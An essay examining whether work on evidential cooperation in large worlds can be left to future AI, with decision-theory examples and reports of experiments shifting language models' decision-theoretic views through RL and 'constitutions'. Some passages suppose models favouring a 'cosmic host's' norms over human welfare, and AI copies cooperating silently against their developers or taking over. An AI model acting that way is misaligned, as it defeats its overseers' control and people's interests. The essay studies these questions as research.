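# The objection that evidential cooperation can be left to future AI

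## What evidential cooperation is and why timing matters

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is a proposal about how to act if the universe is very large and contains many agents who reason much as you do. Its proponents hold that helping the values of such agents gives you evidence that they are helping yours, and that this can be reason enough to help even though no signal will ever pass between you and them. Someone who accepts all of this can still object to working on ECL today, on the grounds that aligned superintelligent successors, or a civilization that has reflected for a long time, will understand it and carry it out far better than anyone can now. The objector concludes that what people do about ECL at present matters little and that they should spend their effort elsewhere.

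### Playing against a copy

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if both defect than if both cooperate. Chi Nguyen and Will Aldred use a version with two buttons in *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* (2024). The "defect" button adds $1 to your own payoff, and the "cooperate" button adds $2 to the other player's. You care only about your own money, choose without seeing the other player's choice, and never deal with them again. Defecting earns you $1 more whether the other player cooperates ($3 instead of $2) or defects ($1 instead of nothing).

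Now suppose the other player is an exact copy of you. Two copies who reason the same way in the same circumstances will press the same button, so either you both cooperate and get $2 each, or you both defect and get $1 each.

Philosophers disagree about whether that fact should affect your choice. Under causal decision theory (CDT), you should choose the act with the best expected causal effects. Your choice has no effect on your copy's, so you should defect. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), you should choose the act that would be the best news about how things turn out. Learning that you cooperated would be better news than learning that you defected, so you should cooperate. The two theories also disagree about Newcomb's problem, the standard test case. You can take a closed box, or take both it and a second box that holds $1,000. A highly reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in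 the closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. As Yoaav Isaacs and Benjamin Levinstein explain in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, the evidential theorist takes only the closed box, because doing so is strong evidence that it contains the million. The causal theorist takes both, because the choice can't change what is already in the closed box.

Exact copies don't matter much in practice, but near-copies might. Nguyen and Aldred go through a series of cases: a copy of you with different-coloured shoes, a copy made a year ago who has lived somewhere else since, an identical twin, a random human, and a random intelligent being of any kind. The shoes make almost no difference, but further along the series your choice becomes weaker evidence about the other agent's choice. Acausal influence is the usual name for the degree to which your choice is evidence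 about another agent's choice when neither of you can cause anything to happen to the other.

Lukas Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* (2023) repeatedly uses a game in which each player may pay $1 to send the other $10. Let p be the probability that the other player pays if you don't, and p + d the probability that they pay if you do. Then d is your acausal influence.

- Expected value of paying: 10(p + d) − 1
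- Expected value of not paying: 10p
- Difference: 10d − 1

EDT therefore favours paying when 10d > 1, that is, when d > 0.1. Against an exact copy, d is 1 and paying is worth $9 to you. At d = 0.5 it is worth $4, and at d = 0.05 you lose 50 cents on average. Because p cancels out, it doesn't matter how likely the other player was to pay anyway. A causal theorist never pays, because they give the other player's payment the same probability whether or not they pay themselves, which amounts to setting d to zero.

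The value of d depends on what you know. Once you have found out what the other player did, your own choice gives you no further evidence about it, which is why some proponents of ECL want early commitments.

CDT has wide academic support, as Nguyen and Aldred acknowledge in their later FAQ, *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* (2024). But the question of timing only arises for someone who takes ECL's decision theory seriously, so what follows assumes it for the sake of argument.

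### From two players to a very large universe

Caspar Oesterheld, in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), starts from a larger game, adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people receive the same letter. Each can reply C, which adds $2 to everyone else's payoff, or D, which adds $5 to their own. If all twenty reply C, they get $38 each, and if all reply D, they get $5 each. By the same calculation as before, cooperating pays when 38d > 5, or when d is above roughly 0.13. With a thousand other players, it would pay when d is above 0.0025. You therefore need less influence over each player as the number of players grows.

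Hofstadter called this kind of cooperation superrationality. On Earth it rarely matters much, because people usually have far better evidence about what their neighbours will do than their own choice provides, and Oesterheld accepts that the conditions for it seldom hold here. The idea is interesting because there may be an enormous number of players about whom we know next to nothing. Nguyen and Aldred describe three ways such players might exist, any one of which would be enough: space may be infinite, our universe may be one bubble in an inflationary multiverse, or quantum mechanics may describe many branching worlds. If none of these holds and the universe is merely very big, the case is less certain, because estimates of how often intelligent life arises vary so widely.

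We could never reach most of these places, even at the speed of light, so the players can't send each other anything. But each can change its own region in ways the others would approve of. In Oesterheld's example, you care only about reducing suffering, and you live where little suffering is left. You can reduce it a bit further, a gain of 1 by your values, or create a society of happy people who make art and do science, worth 100 to distant agents who value such things. Elsewhere, an agent who cares about art and interestingness has nearly run out of ways to add to them, but her world is still full of wars and suffering animals that she could easily help. Neither of you will ever learn what the other did. But if she reasons as you do, your choosing to create the society is evidence that she chooses to help the animals, which by your values is worth far more than the gain of 1 you gave up.

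Evidential cooperation works only for people with certain values. If you care only about your family or this planet, you don't benefit from what a distant agent does for suffering animals, so you have given something up for nothing. In *Implications of ECL* (2023), Finnveden calls the values that ECL needs "universe-wide values". These are values that would be dominated by what happens outside the region we can physically affect, if we could have a large enough impact there. Few people have only universe-wide values, but Finnveden expects the argument to be relevant to anyone who has some.

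The condition applies to the other side too. We can't help a distant agent that wants to eat ice cream, since we can't deliver any, but we could help one that wants there to be lots of green triangles in our part of the universe because it finds them funny. Both examples come from Nguyen and Aldred's FAQ, and the second shows that the values in question need not look much like morality.

The twenty-player game leaves out a complication. In a large universe, some of the agents who reason like you will also want what you want, and you would rather they kept pursuing it. Nguyen and Aldred consider a case with a million agents, of whom 10,000 share your values and 990,000 value things you are indifferent to. Each can produce $1 worth of what it values, or $3 worth spread evenly over what all million value. Your choice raises the probability that another agent chooses the same way by 0.002 if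 it shares your values and by 0.001 if it doesn't. If you keep to your own values, those values gain about $21, nearly all of it from like-minded agents who do the same. If you cooperate, they gain about $30, of which $29.70 comes from the 990,000 agents with other values.

If both influences are halved, cooperation still wins, by about $15 to $11. In a big enough population, the ratio between the two influences still matters a great deal, but their absolute size doesn't. If your influence over the strangers falls below about 0.0007 while the other stays at 0.002, cooperation is no longer the better choice. Nobody knows what the real ratio is. In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* (2025), Anthony DiGiovanni sketches a model on which agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who don't. DiGiovanni thinks this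 is a key reason to doubt that ECL should guide what humans and early AIs do, and probably what advanced superintelligences do as well.

ECL is easy to confuse with what is usually called acausal trade, in which one party works out what the other will do, perhaps by simulating it, and helps only if the other would help in return. Finnveden distinguishes cooperating in a one-shot dilemma because you and your counterpart are similar from cooperating because you think your counterpart is predicting you and will respond to what it infers. ECL relies on similarity and doesn't require either party to model the other in detail, so humans can take part even though they have no way of simulating an alien civilization.

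The agent you help doesn't have to be the one who helps you. Nguyen and Aldred imagine three agents in a ring. A can keep $1 or give B $4, B can keep $1 or give C $5, and C can keep $2 or give A $7. Only C can help A, and A can't help C. But if all three know that they think alike, A can see the choice as keeping or giving, expect C to see it the same way, and give. A then ends up with $7 instead of $1. This can work even if the physical actions have nothing in common (in the original example, one agent claps her hands and another whirs her antenna), as long as the agents frame the decision the same way.

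### Where the arguments come from

The literature is small and consists mostly of online essays. Oesterheld introduced the idea as "multiverse-wide superrationality" in a long paper that the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, dates to 10 August 2017. The notion that later minds would be better at this already appears in that paper's abstract, where Oesterheld recommends making sure that our descendants, "who will be smarter", take part in superrational cooperation.

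The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group where some of the work on ECL took place, keeps a list of that work, the *Overview*, which has no entries for 2019 to 2022. In July 2023, Johannes Treutlein's *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* treated ECL as a bargaining problem between parties who are unsure of each other's values and circumstances. In August 2023 Finnveden, who then worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published a series of posts on what ECL might imply in practice, several of them about AI. Nguyen and Aldred posted their explainer on 24 February 2024 and the FAQ some time afterwards. The FAQ briefly answers whether ECL is time-sensitive, and together with Finnveden's posts it contains most of what proponents have written in reply to the objection. The Center on Long-Term Risk says that ECL is not currently one of its research priorities.

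### Who the successors are

"Successors" means the later people or AI systems that will decide what Earth's civilization does with its resources. They might be humans advised by AI, AI systems acting for humans, or AI systems that have taken over. An aligned AI has the values its makers intended, while a misaligned AI has values that differ greatly from what the species that built it intended. Finnveden applies this definition to other planets too, so an alien species whose values we would find repellent has still built aligned AI if the AI shares those values. The objection usually assumes that successors will be aligned. If misaligned AI ends up in charge of this region, "leave it to them" would mean leaving evidential cooperation to AI with values that humans did not intend.

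The other version of the objection relies on the long reflection, a proposed period in which a civilization that has made itself secure settles moral and philosophical questions before making any irreversible decisions. ECL would be one of many questions to consider during that period. Finnveden similarly writes of a "healthy and philosophically competent civilization" to which we could hand such questions.

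Timing matters because each party in ECL helps the others through what it does with its own region, and present-day humans, who occupy one planet, do very little with theirs. If Earth's civilization ever spreads through the space within its reach, almost everything it could do for distant values will be up to the successors, who will also know more about what those values are. So a person who takes ECL seriously today can do small things directly or try to change what the successors do. The objection holds that the direct help is negligible and that trying to influence the successors is unnecessary, because capable successors will come to practice ECL on their own.

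Waiting is also a choice, and by the reasoning behind evidential cooperation, it is evidence that other civilizations at our stage will wait too. If their successors then never take up cooperation, we lose whatever those successors would have done to promote our values.

Finnveden still largely agrees with the objection. Faced with most questions about what humanity should eventually do, Finnveden is "inclined to defer them to the future" and looks instead for anything that urgently needs doing now.

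## The case for leaving it to successors

No single author seems to have defended the whole objection in print. Its parts come mostly from people who work on ECL, each of whom grants some of them. Put together, the argument runs like this:

1. Successors will know far more than we do about which values exist elsewhere in the universe and how common they are.
2. Successors will control nearly all the resources that Earth's civilization could ever use to help those values.
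3. Successors will be better at decision theory, so they will be better at judging whether ECL is right and what it asks of them.
4. Successors will reach the right view of ECL, and act on it, whatever people do about it today.
5. People who try to act on ECL today are likely to make mistakes, and they may not be able to undo some of them.

Therefore, people today should do little or nothing about ECL and put their effort into other things.

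### Which premises do the work

The first three premises are easy to believe, but they show only that successors are better placed than we are, not that present effort is pointless. If nearly everything depends on what successors do, a small change in what they do could be worth more than anything we could do directly. Suppose, for illustration, that the direct help we can give distant values today is worth 1 unit to you, and that having successors practise ECL well is worth a million. Work that raised the chance of their doing so by one in ten thousand would then be worth 100 units. The more successors will know and control, the more such work would be worth, so an objector who stresses their advantages strengthens the case for it.

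So the objector also needs premise 4. If successors will practise ECL well whatever we do, no present work can raise the chance that they do, however much is at stake. But "whatever we do" has to be almost literally true, because with these numbers even a one-in-a-million change in that chance would be worth as much as all the direct help. Nguyen and Aldred's own case for acting now depends largely on whether successors' views would converge in this way.

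Premise 5 offers another way to reach the conclusion. Perhaps we could change what successors do but can't tell which changes would be improvements. If an attempt to influence them is as likely to do a given amount of harm as the same amount of good, its expected value is zero however high the stakes. An objector who argues this way can accept that successors might get ECL wrong.

Premise 2 also counts against direct help between civilizations at our stage, since each could do as little for the others as we can.

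### How much the proponents grant

The first two premises are essentially Finnveden's own reasons for thinking that future actors will be better placed to act on ECL. Finnveden takes this as a reason to look for ways to affect whether and how they do so. But Finnveden would also leave most questions about humanity's eventual course to the future, so the remaining disagreement with the objector is fairly narrow and concerns whether there are exceptions that can't wait.

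Finnveden also gives some of the best support for premise 5. People might make unwise commitments because they believe they are in a commitment race, where each party hurries to bind itself before the others do. They might also learn too much too early, since someone who follows EDT can only influence what they haven't yet found out. Finnveden suggests it might be good to keep early AI systems from thinking about these topics until both they and we are more competent. Somebody would have to arrange that delay, though, and Finnveden thinks careful thought now might reduce the risks.

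In *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, Nguyen and Aldred defer more specific questions. They say that we can cooperate with some of the evolved civilizations and artificial superintelligences that exist, but that it isn't clear which. Decision-making might fall into several clusters, with acausal influence within each cluster but not between them. A distant superintelligence might already know everything about us, in which case our actions may be fixed from its point of view, leaving it nothing to influence. Influence may also run in only one direction, so that the agents whose choices you affect don't affect yours. Nguyen and Aldred recommend leaving the details to the future and, for now, choosing actions that a broad range of agents would welcome and that sacrifice little of what we value. They also mention unpublished work according to which agents' options differ so much that ECL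 becomes irrelevant, though their best guess is that it remains relevant.

A reader's comment under the FAQ comes closest to the full objection. The commenter thinks people are unlikely to solve decision theory in time to trust an AI with a human-specified theory, at least for decisions as consequential as whether to do ECL. The commenter would rather make sure that AI is philosophically competent and let it solve decision theory "using its own superior intellect" first. The commenter thus accepts premise 3 in full but stops short of premise 4, because someone still has to make the AI philosophically competent. In reply, Nguyen agrees with much of the comment and admits that a lack of exciting ideas for what to do is part of the reason for not being "all in" on the agenda.

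Oesterheld goes no further than this, and says that perhaps the most important intervention is making sure that future superintelligent AIs reason correctly about decision theory. This would hardly be a priority if they were certain to do so anyway.

### A warning from someone who accepts the decision theory

Joe Carlsmith, in *Can you control the past?* (2021), argues that a prisoner's dilemma between two identical deterministic programs basically shows that CDT is wrong. Carlsmith is therefore sympathetic to the ideas behind ECL, but has a "strong suspicion" that anyone who tries to apply them across a multiverse now, while we understand so little, will later seem to have been badly mistaken. Carlsmith thinks this could happen even if the ideas themselves are correct.

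The reason is a pattern that Carlsmith takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and calls the ladder of deliberation. An intervention seems good at first, then bad after more thought, then good again, with no clear end. After a few reversals, you should stop trusting your current verdict. Carlsmith thinks we are still on "a pretty early rung" on this subject.

One of Carlsmith's examples shows how easily a reversal can happen. Suppose you want other people to vote. Voting yourself might be evidence that they will, if they decide as you do. However, most voters have never heard of evidential decision theory. As the researcher Abram Demski has pointed out, the more your decision rests on this kind of unusual reasoning, the less it correlates with the decisions of people who reason in ordinary ways. Your vote may be evidence only about whether other decision theorists will vote. But many people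 might be following a rough version of the same reasoning without knowing it. Carlsmith treats this as an open empirical question.

All this supports premise 5, though more as a judgement from experience than as an argument. It also applies more to acting on ECL than to studying it. Carlsmith advises being careful and generally avoiding things that look stupid by ordinary standards, but the essay ends by calling the nature and implications of acausal control worth attention.

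### Whether people can do it at all

Carlsmith doubts that people would do this well. In *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* (dated June 2023 but published later), Jim Buhler doubts that they can do it in any useful sense. Buhler fully accepts that, in theory, any human should take part in ECL, but sees a difficulty in turning that conclusion into a change in behaviour.

Buhler's example is Alice, a young adult who wants to spend her career reducing the risk of suffering on an enormous scale. Hearing about ECL should change her plans only if some of the agents whose decisions correlate with hers have different values. She must be able to find out, at least roughly, what those values are and how common they are among those agents. She must also know of an action that would serve a compromise between all these values better than her original plan would. Buhler mainly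 disputes that she could find out what the values are.

The argument starts from the premise that two agents' decisions correlate only if the agents share a decision theory and also process information similarly enough, and have seen compatible enough evidence, to reach the same beliefs about whether their decisions correlate. Humans are so erratic that these conditions are hard to meet. Alice might respond differently to the same argument depending on her mood, or on the status and voice of whoever presents it. Even two versions of Alice on different days might not meet the conditions. Buhler gives himself as another example. On an ambitious day he would work through the conditions for correlation and calculate whether to cooperate, but on a lazy day he would assume there was no correlation worth looking for and defect.

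Suppose that Alice, just after lunch, plays one prisoner's dilemma against herself before lunch and another against a randomly chosen cooperator from elsewhere in the multiverse. Buhler expects you to bet that Alice's decision correlates with her earlier self's. If you would, you probably agree that correlation usually comes from a shared origin, such as common genes, experiences or mental architecture. The decisions of two agents with separate histories could also correlate, but that should be rare. Similarly, two animals that look and behave exactly alike are usually related.

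A shared origin also shapes what agents value, so most agents who correlate with Alice will want roughly what she wants, and she doesn't need to trade with them. The others must have come to correlate with her by some narrow and unusual route, so she can't assume their values are typical of cooperators in general. Predicting their values would require simulations detailed enough to track the effects of tiny differences, which would probably use more resources than she could gain. Buhler thinks that if she guesses instead, she is much more likely to give something up for nothing than to profit, so she should act as if she had never heard of ECL.

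The erratic psychology matters less here than it seems to. If it weakened Alice's correlation with everybody equally, cooperation could still be worthwhile, as it was in the million-agent example when both influences were halved. Buhler treats correlation as all or nothing for simplicity, which hides this. The step about shared origins is the real threat to ECL, but the lunch example only partly supports it. The example compares a near-copy with a stranger, but many of the agents who share Alice's concern about suffering will also be strangers, who otherwise have no more in common with her than strangers who care about art. How much near-copies change the result depends on how many there are, which nobody knows. Buhler says the essay states its views more strongly than he held them and may no longer reflect what he thinks.

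Finnveden has considered much the same question for two groups of humans, those who mainly want to create good things in the long-term future and those who mainly want to prevent bad ones. The argument for helping the other group is almost identical whichever group you belong to, which suggests that your response to it is similar evidence about how people in each group will respond. But your decision may be stronger evidence about people who are especially like you and in similar situations, and shared values may be part of that similarity. Finnveden is quite uncertain but leans towards thinking that the difference in the strength of the evidence about the two groups isn't huge.

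### Acting without knowing the values

Oesterheld anticipated both halves of Buhler's argument. Oesterheld answers the idea that we correlate only with close copies by noting that a very large set of possible minds could share a decision theory, since an agent can follow EDT and want almost anything. Agents with other values could therefore reason as we do, but Buhler argues that following the same decision theory is only one of the conditions.

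Oesterheld concedes that we know too little about other agents' values to say what ECL recommends about abortion, mass surveillance or the death penalty. Buhler quotes Oesterheld's statement of the sceptic's conclusion, that we will never know how common any other value system is and so should never take a specific one into account. Oesterheld answers by pointing to two kinds of action that don't require much knowledge.

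Some actions don't require us to know other agents' values now, provided that future agents will be able to learn them. We can research those values, spread the idea of ECL, or try to ensure that AI systems cooperate. We can also act on the little we already know. Extraterrestrials surely care less than humans do about the Bible or the United States, and many probably care about satisfying the preferences of others who can reciprocate. So Oesterheld suggests giving somewhat more weight to widely shared concerns, and moderating values that are probably extreme by the standards of the multiverse. A utilitarian, who cares only about welfare, might also consider other things, although Oesterheld admits that it isn't clear which.

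Moderating your values in this way makes sense only if the agents who correlate with you are a reasonably typical sample, and Buhler denies that they are. Preparing for better-informed successors to cooperate is easier to defend, because nobody has to guess those agents' values now. But it wouldn't help if the agents who correlate with our successors mostly wanted what our successors want, because then there would be little to trade, however much our successors learned about the rest of the universe.

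Nguyen and Aldred propose that people could take part now, without knowing the values of the agents they cooperate with, by committing to do their best from now on for those agents' combined values. They think that this commitment would occur naturally to many different agents, and that all of them are in a similar enough position when deciding whether to make it. Another comment on the FAQ raises doubts about whether humans can make such a commitment. Sincerely intending to help doesn't ensure that your future self will. Your future self will be deciding whether to do some particular thing, and that decision may be evidence only about agents who face a similar one. You could try to change your character instead, perhaps by spending time among people with different values, but the more specific the method, the less your decision resembles anyone else's.

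### What the sceptics imply about successors

The Center on Long-Term Risk lists DiGiovanni's post under 26 December 2025, but the argument is older. Buhler cites the post as written in 2023 and published in 2024, and considers it a better statement of the same case. DiGiovanni has since written that the post "basically holds up" but that other topics are more important.

Buhler's and DiGiovanni's arguments both favour doing nothing about ECL today, but only Buhler's fits the claim that successors will do it well. Much of what Buhler describes applies only to humans. An AI system whose conclusions didn't depend on its mood or on who was speaking might correlate with a much wider range of minds. If so, successors can usefully practise ECL and people can't, which would support the objection. DiGiovanni, however, expects superintelligences to have much the same problem as humans. If they also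 correlate mostly with agents who share their values, nobody will ever gain much from ECL. Working on it now would then be pointless, but successors couldn't secure much benefit for us either.

An objector can't hold both views at once but can be unsure which is right. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that DiGiovanni is right about superintelligences, and that ECL would be worth nothing to them if so. The expected stakes in the earlier example then fall from a million units to half a million, and work that raises the chance of success by one in ten thousand is worth 50 units instead of 100. To show that this work is worth nothing, the objector would still have to argue that successors will succeed without our help, or that our attempts to help would do as much harm as good.

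## The reply that successors may not do it, or may do it badly

The objection needs successors to practise ECL well whatever people do today. In *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, Nguyen and Aldred describe three ways this could fail, each of which might leave no chance to put things right later:

1. We build misaligned AI.
2. We build AI that obeys the people in charge of it, but those people don't want it to consider ECL.
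3. We build AI that shares our values but makes grave errors when it begins to think about ECL, because nothing in its development guarded against them.

They say this reply is most plausible if views on decision theory and acausal influence don't converge, so that what future people and AI systems conclude about ECL depends partly on what we do this decade.

Convergence would help in some of these cases more than in others. If decision theory is like mathematics, even misaligned AI could get it right, since an AI with strange goals could still reason well about Newcomb's problem. Distant civilizations would then still have a partner here, though one whose values we don't share. In the second case, the AI's conclusions make no difference unless somebody asks for them, so the people in charge would have to converge too. In the third, the AI might reach the right view eventually but do something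 irreversible first. The objector therefore needs everyone to agree before anyone makes an irreversible decision, not just after unlimited reflection. A long reflection would allow for that, but somebody would have to arrange it.

### Evidence from language models

Nobody can test superintelligent successors, but current language models offer some evidence about how an AI system comes to hold a view on decision theory. In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions about problems like Newcomb's. They found that models which reasoned better about these problems, and more capable models generally, were more likely to take only the closed box, according to *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder* (2026). In June 2025, another tester found that every model they tried did so. The questions have since grown into a benchmark called DTBench, which according to the research group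 Epoch AI has 407 questions with objectively correct answers and 130 about a model's attitudes.

This trend favours the objector, because if more capable models tend to move away from CDT, successors may do so without our help. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026) reports that the more advanced models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were each asked for the correct decision theory 100 times, and both chose functional decision theory (FDT) every time. Under FDT, an agent should take account of logical connections between its own choice and the choices of others, so FDT's supporters generally cooperate with exact copies of themselves.

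However, models that agree about copies may still disagree about ECL. FDT has no clear formal statement, and as Nguyen and Aldred point out, it isn't clear whether or how it extends to near-copies, let alone to aliens. The models may also agree partly because they learned from much the same writing. One commenter on the Kimi experiment suspects that models simply tell people what those people expect to hear, since most people who bring up FDT are fans of it.

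The models also don't apply one theory consistently. Cooper, who works on decision theory, reviewed 17 attitude questions on which Claude Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with the EDT answer. Cooper thinks FDT gives the same answer as EDT on 13 of them, so a preference for FDT can't explain those disagreements.

The main result of the Kimi experiment is a bigger problem for the objection. The researchers trained the model Kimi K2.6 on prisoner's dilemmas against another instance of itself. If both instances cooperated, each earned one point, and if both defected, neither earned any. If only one defected, the defector earned two points and the cooperator lost one. For each prompt, the researchers sampled 16 responses, scored each by the average payoff it would get against the others, and reinforced those that scored above the group's average.

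Suppose 90% of a large group cooperates. A cooperator can expect 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 points and a defector 1.8, so the training makes defection more likely. It continues to do so as cooperation becomes rarer, even though the average score falls. In effect, the training favors whichever response scores best with the others held fixed, which is how a causal decision theorist chooses.

The prompts were small stories, such as one about two market stalls choosing their prices, and never used words like "cooperate" or "decision theory". Yet after training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct theory. On the 130 attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two moved the other way. Kimi still answered just under 90% of the capability questions correctly. Apparently a model can be good at reasoning about these problems and still favor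 either theory, depending on how its developers trained it.

The researchers designed the experiment to produce this effect with little effort and think real training is very unlikely to reproduce it so directly. They also accept that developers may be able to override the effect easily. In the comments, one reader argues that AI companies have huge commercial incentives to make their systems cooperate with each other. Another replies that "son-of-CDT", the decision procedure a causal decision theorist would choose to build into a successor, would satisfy those incentives. It can cooperate wherever cooperation benefits its makers, but they gain nothing from helping civilizations they will never meet. In a third comment, a reader suggests that training for cooperation with copies would probably encourage EDT or FDT anyway, because those are the main theories recommending it that a model has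 already learned about.

I find the second commenter's worry the most serious of these, because of the lack of feedback.

A company will notice if its own AI systems fail to work together, but nobody on Earth will ever find out if an AI is wrong about distant civilizations.

Written instructions can change a model's views too. *ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI* (2026) describes tests based on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a "cosmic host", a set of advanced civilizations whose preferences may amount to norms that we and our AI should follow. In each of 30 scenarios, a model chose between protecting human welfare, reducing suffering and following the host's norms. Gemini 3 Pro chose the host's norms 18% of the time without special instructions and 35% after reading a "constitution" that drew heavily on ECL. The same text changed Claude Opus 4.6's rate by only three percentage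 points and made GPT-5.1 less likely to choose the host's norms.

A different constitution left out aliens and simulations and kept only the reasoning about which policies agents in general should adopt. It moved Gemini 3 Pro further, by 25 points, which suggests that the model was responding to the decision theory and not just to the talk of aliens and simulations. On the 2024 attitude questions, the ECL constitution moved Gemini 3 Pro towards EDT by 29 points, Claude Opus 4.5 by 12 and GPT-5.1 by six. One version of OLMo, an open model, moved towards CDT. Most of the scenario tests used only three runs, so the individual figures are rough.

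Much wiser successors could still converge on the same views. A model might drop a view after learning that it came from a quirk of training, and one commenter suggests telling the retrained Kimi about its training to see whether it changes its mind. But the first AI systems to make important decisions may not have reflected for long, and their views will probably depend on what developers do.

### Aligned and misaligned successors

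The work needed depends on whether the AI is aligned. If it is, Finnveden sees two tasks. One is to help humanity become a healthy and philosophically competent civilization, which was already important for other reasons. The other is to avoid irreversible mistakes specific to decision theory, such as the ones people might make in a commitment race.

To illustrate such a race, suppose that two parties have $10 to divide, and each can commit beforehand to accepting no less than $8. If neither commits, they split the money evenly. If only one does, the other gives in and takes $2, but if both do, neither gets anything. You think there is a 20% chance that the other party will commit. If your choice has no bearing on theirs, committing earns you $6.40 on average and holding back earns you $4.40, so you have a reason to hurry. But if your committing would raise the chance that they commit to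 60%, it earns you only $3.20 on average, and you should hold back.

ECL might therefore discourage premature commitments, and Finnveden sees this as a possible reason to spread knowledge of ECL. Finnveden also warns that careless thinking could make the problem worse, since these mistakes come from learning and committing to things in the wrong order. A comment under the FAQ adds that commitment races don't seem to make much sense within ECL alone. They arise when parties predict and respond to one another, which ECL doesn't require. The danger is probably that someone who studies ECL will soon come across these related ideas.

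Finnveden suggests that ECL could do some good if AI is misaligned. ECL might lead the AI to treat humans better, for instance by leaving us a utopia the size of a solar system instead of killing us. This would require some distant agents to care specifically about preserving civilizations like ours, and to prefer this to anything else the AI could do for them with the same resources. ECL might also lead the AI to trade with distant civilizations and avoid conflict with them. That would be good by our values if we care about what those civilizations want, or if ECL gives us reason to.

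Such trade would also benefit the misaligned AI's values, and it is less clear whether we should welcome that. Our decisions are probably weaker evidence about what misaligned AIs do than about what evolved aliens do, because the AIs' minds and circumstances differ more from ours. Finnveden finds it very hard to tell which ways of influencing misaligned AI would make things better. This difficulty is the objector's fifth premise, and it has more force here than for aligned AI.

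### Whether trying is already cooperation

Nguyen and Aldred argue that by working to make future AI practise ECL, we join the reference class of civilizations that genuinely try to cooperate in ECL's sense, so this work is more than another way of leaving ECL to the future. Some of these civilizations will fail, but to a first approximation all of them benefit from those that succeed. The effort has to be genuine because a half-hearted attempt is evidence that civilizations like ours make half-hearted attempts too. By joining, we also make it more likely that others join.

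Suppose that 100 civilizations try and 60 succeed. Each one that succeeds divides 10% of its resources equally among the values of all 100. The 40 that fail have nothing to spend on their own values.

| | Without sharing | With sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Resources for your values if you succeed | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Resources for your values if you fail | 0 | 0.06 |
| Expected value if value is proportional to resources | 0.60 | 0.60 |
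| Expected value if value is the square root of resources | 0.60 | 0.69 |

If twice the resources are worth twice as much to you, sharing gains you nothing on average, because it only moves resources from the successes to the failures. If value instead grows with the square root of resources, the first few units matter most, so sharing works like insurance and raises the expected value by about 0.09.

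That insurance may be worth less than it looks. Universe-wide values concern what happens everywhere, and in a very large universe many civilizations will share your values. About 60% of them will succeed whether or not yours does, so there is little risk to insure against. Insurance would still help if you want some particular thing to exist in each region.

Real gains from trade don't have this weakness. If successful civilizations can help others in ways the recipients value twice as much as having the same resources spent directly on their values, the expected value rises from 0.60 to 0.66, even when value is proportional to resources. So Nguyen and Aldred are right that trying can count as cooperation, but its value depends on how much successors can help one another with a given amount of resources.

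### How much is at stake

Nguyen and Aldred report emails in which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano guessed that finding out what ECL implies we should do, and designing AI accordingly, might achieve about 20% of the good that aligned AI would, with a reasonable chance that the true figure is close to 0% or 100%. Christiano also guessed that this work might be 20% as tractable as alignment, and put its overall value at 5–10% of alignment's. The two 20% figures multiply to 4%, but Christiano thinks ECL could also add value on top of alignment. In a later addition, Christiano called both 20% figures too low. If each were 30%, the product would be 9%.

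The 5–10% figure comes from comparing two imaginary cases. In one, an angel tells us what ECL recommends, how seriously to take it and whether we could get it implemented. In the other, the angel tells us everything we need to know about alignment. The comparison therefore doesn't show what one more researcher would achieve in either field. An objector can also reply that successors will find the answers about ECL anyway, which would make receiving them early much less valuable.

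### Ways of influencing future AI, and the cost

The commenter who wanted AI to solve decision theory for itself first asked Nguyen and Aldred how anyone could make future AI more likely to practise ECL. Nguyen suggested ways to make AI philosophically competent. Researchers could use benchmarks to study how a model's views on decision theory change under different conditions, and whether its competence in the subject keeps pace with its other abilities. They could then try to remove views that are accidents of training. The Kimi experiment is a first step in this direction. Nguyen also suggested looking for properties that a good decision theory should have, since we may be more confident of those than of any complete theory.

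Researchers can measure competence without first deciding who is right. Epoch AI describes another benchmark, LMCA, which tests how closely a model's ratings of 1,461 arguments in decision theory, philosophy and AI safety match those of experts. In these fields, people can often judge an argument even though they disagree about the conclusion. A developer could train for this kind of skill without building in an answer about ECL.

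For AI that we fail to align, Nguyen proposes making its values more open to compromise, for example by giving it diminishing returns to resources. In the example of the 100 civilizations, an AI with square-root values could benefit from sharing even without gains from trade. This works only if we can influence the values of an AI that we don't fully control, which Nguyen acknowledges is uncertain.

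Nguyen also raises the possibility of telling AI about ECL early, so that it doesn't reduce its acausal influence before it understands what it would be giving up. Finnveden suggests nearly the opposite, keeping early AI away from these topics. Both suggestions are tentative, and Nguyen allows that there may be no rush. But someone who wanted to act today would have to choose between them, and the choice might matter a great deal.

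Nguyen and Aldred admit that work on ECL might reduce the chance of solving alignment. Suppose, for illustration, that we have a 50% chance of building aligned AI, and that misaligned AI is worth 20% as much as aligned AI if it practises ECL well and worth nothing otherwise. Raising the chance that misaligned AI practises ECL well from zero to 10% would then add 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.01, or 1% of the value of aligned AI. Lowering the chance of alignment by one percentage point would cancel almost all of that gain.

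The conflict may go beyond competition for researchers' time. Copies of an AI that cooperate without communicating could do so against their developers. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* notes that some ways of taking over might be harder for misaligned AI systems that follow CDT, and one commenter counts a tendency towards CDT among the few safety benefits that ordinary training brings without extra effort. Training a model to favour ECL's kind of reasoning before anyone can trust its values would give up some of that protection. Measuring how models' views form and improving their ability to judge arguments both carry much less of this risk.

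## Early commitments and present priorities

A successor could fully accept ECL and still have less to gain from it than people do now, because ECL relies on not knowing what the other agents have done, and successors will probably know much more than we do. The objection's first premise, that successors will be better informed, may therefore also be a reason not to wait.

### How learning can cost you influence

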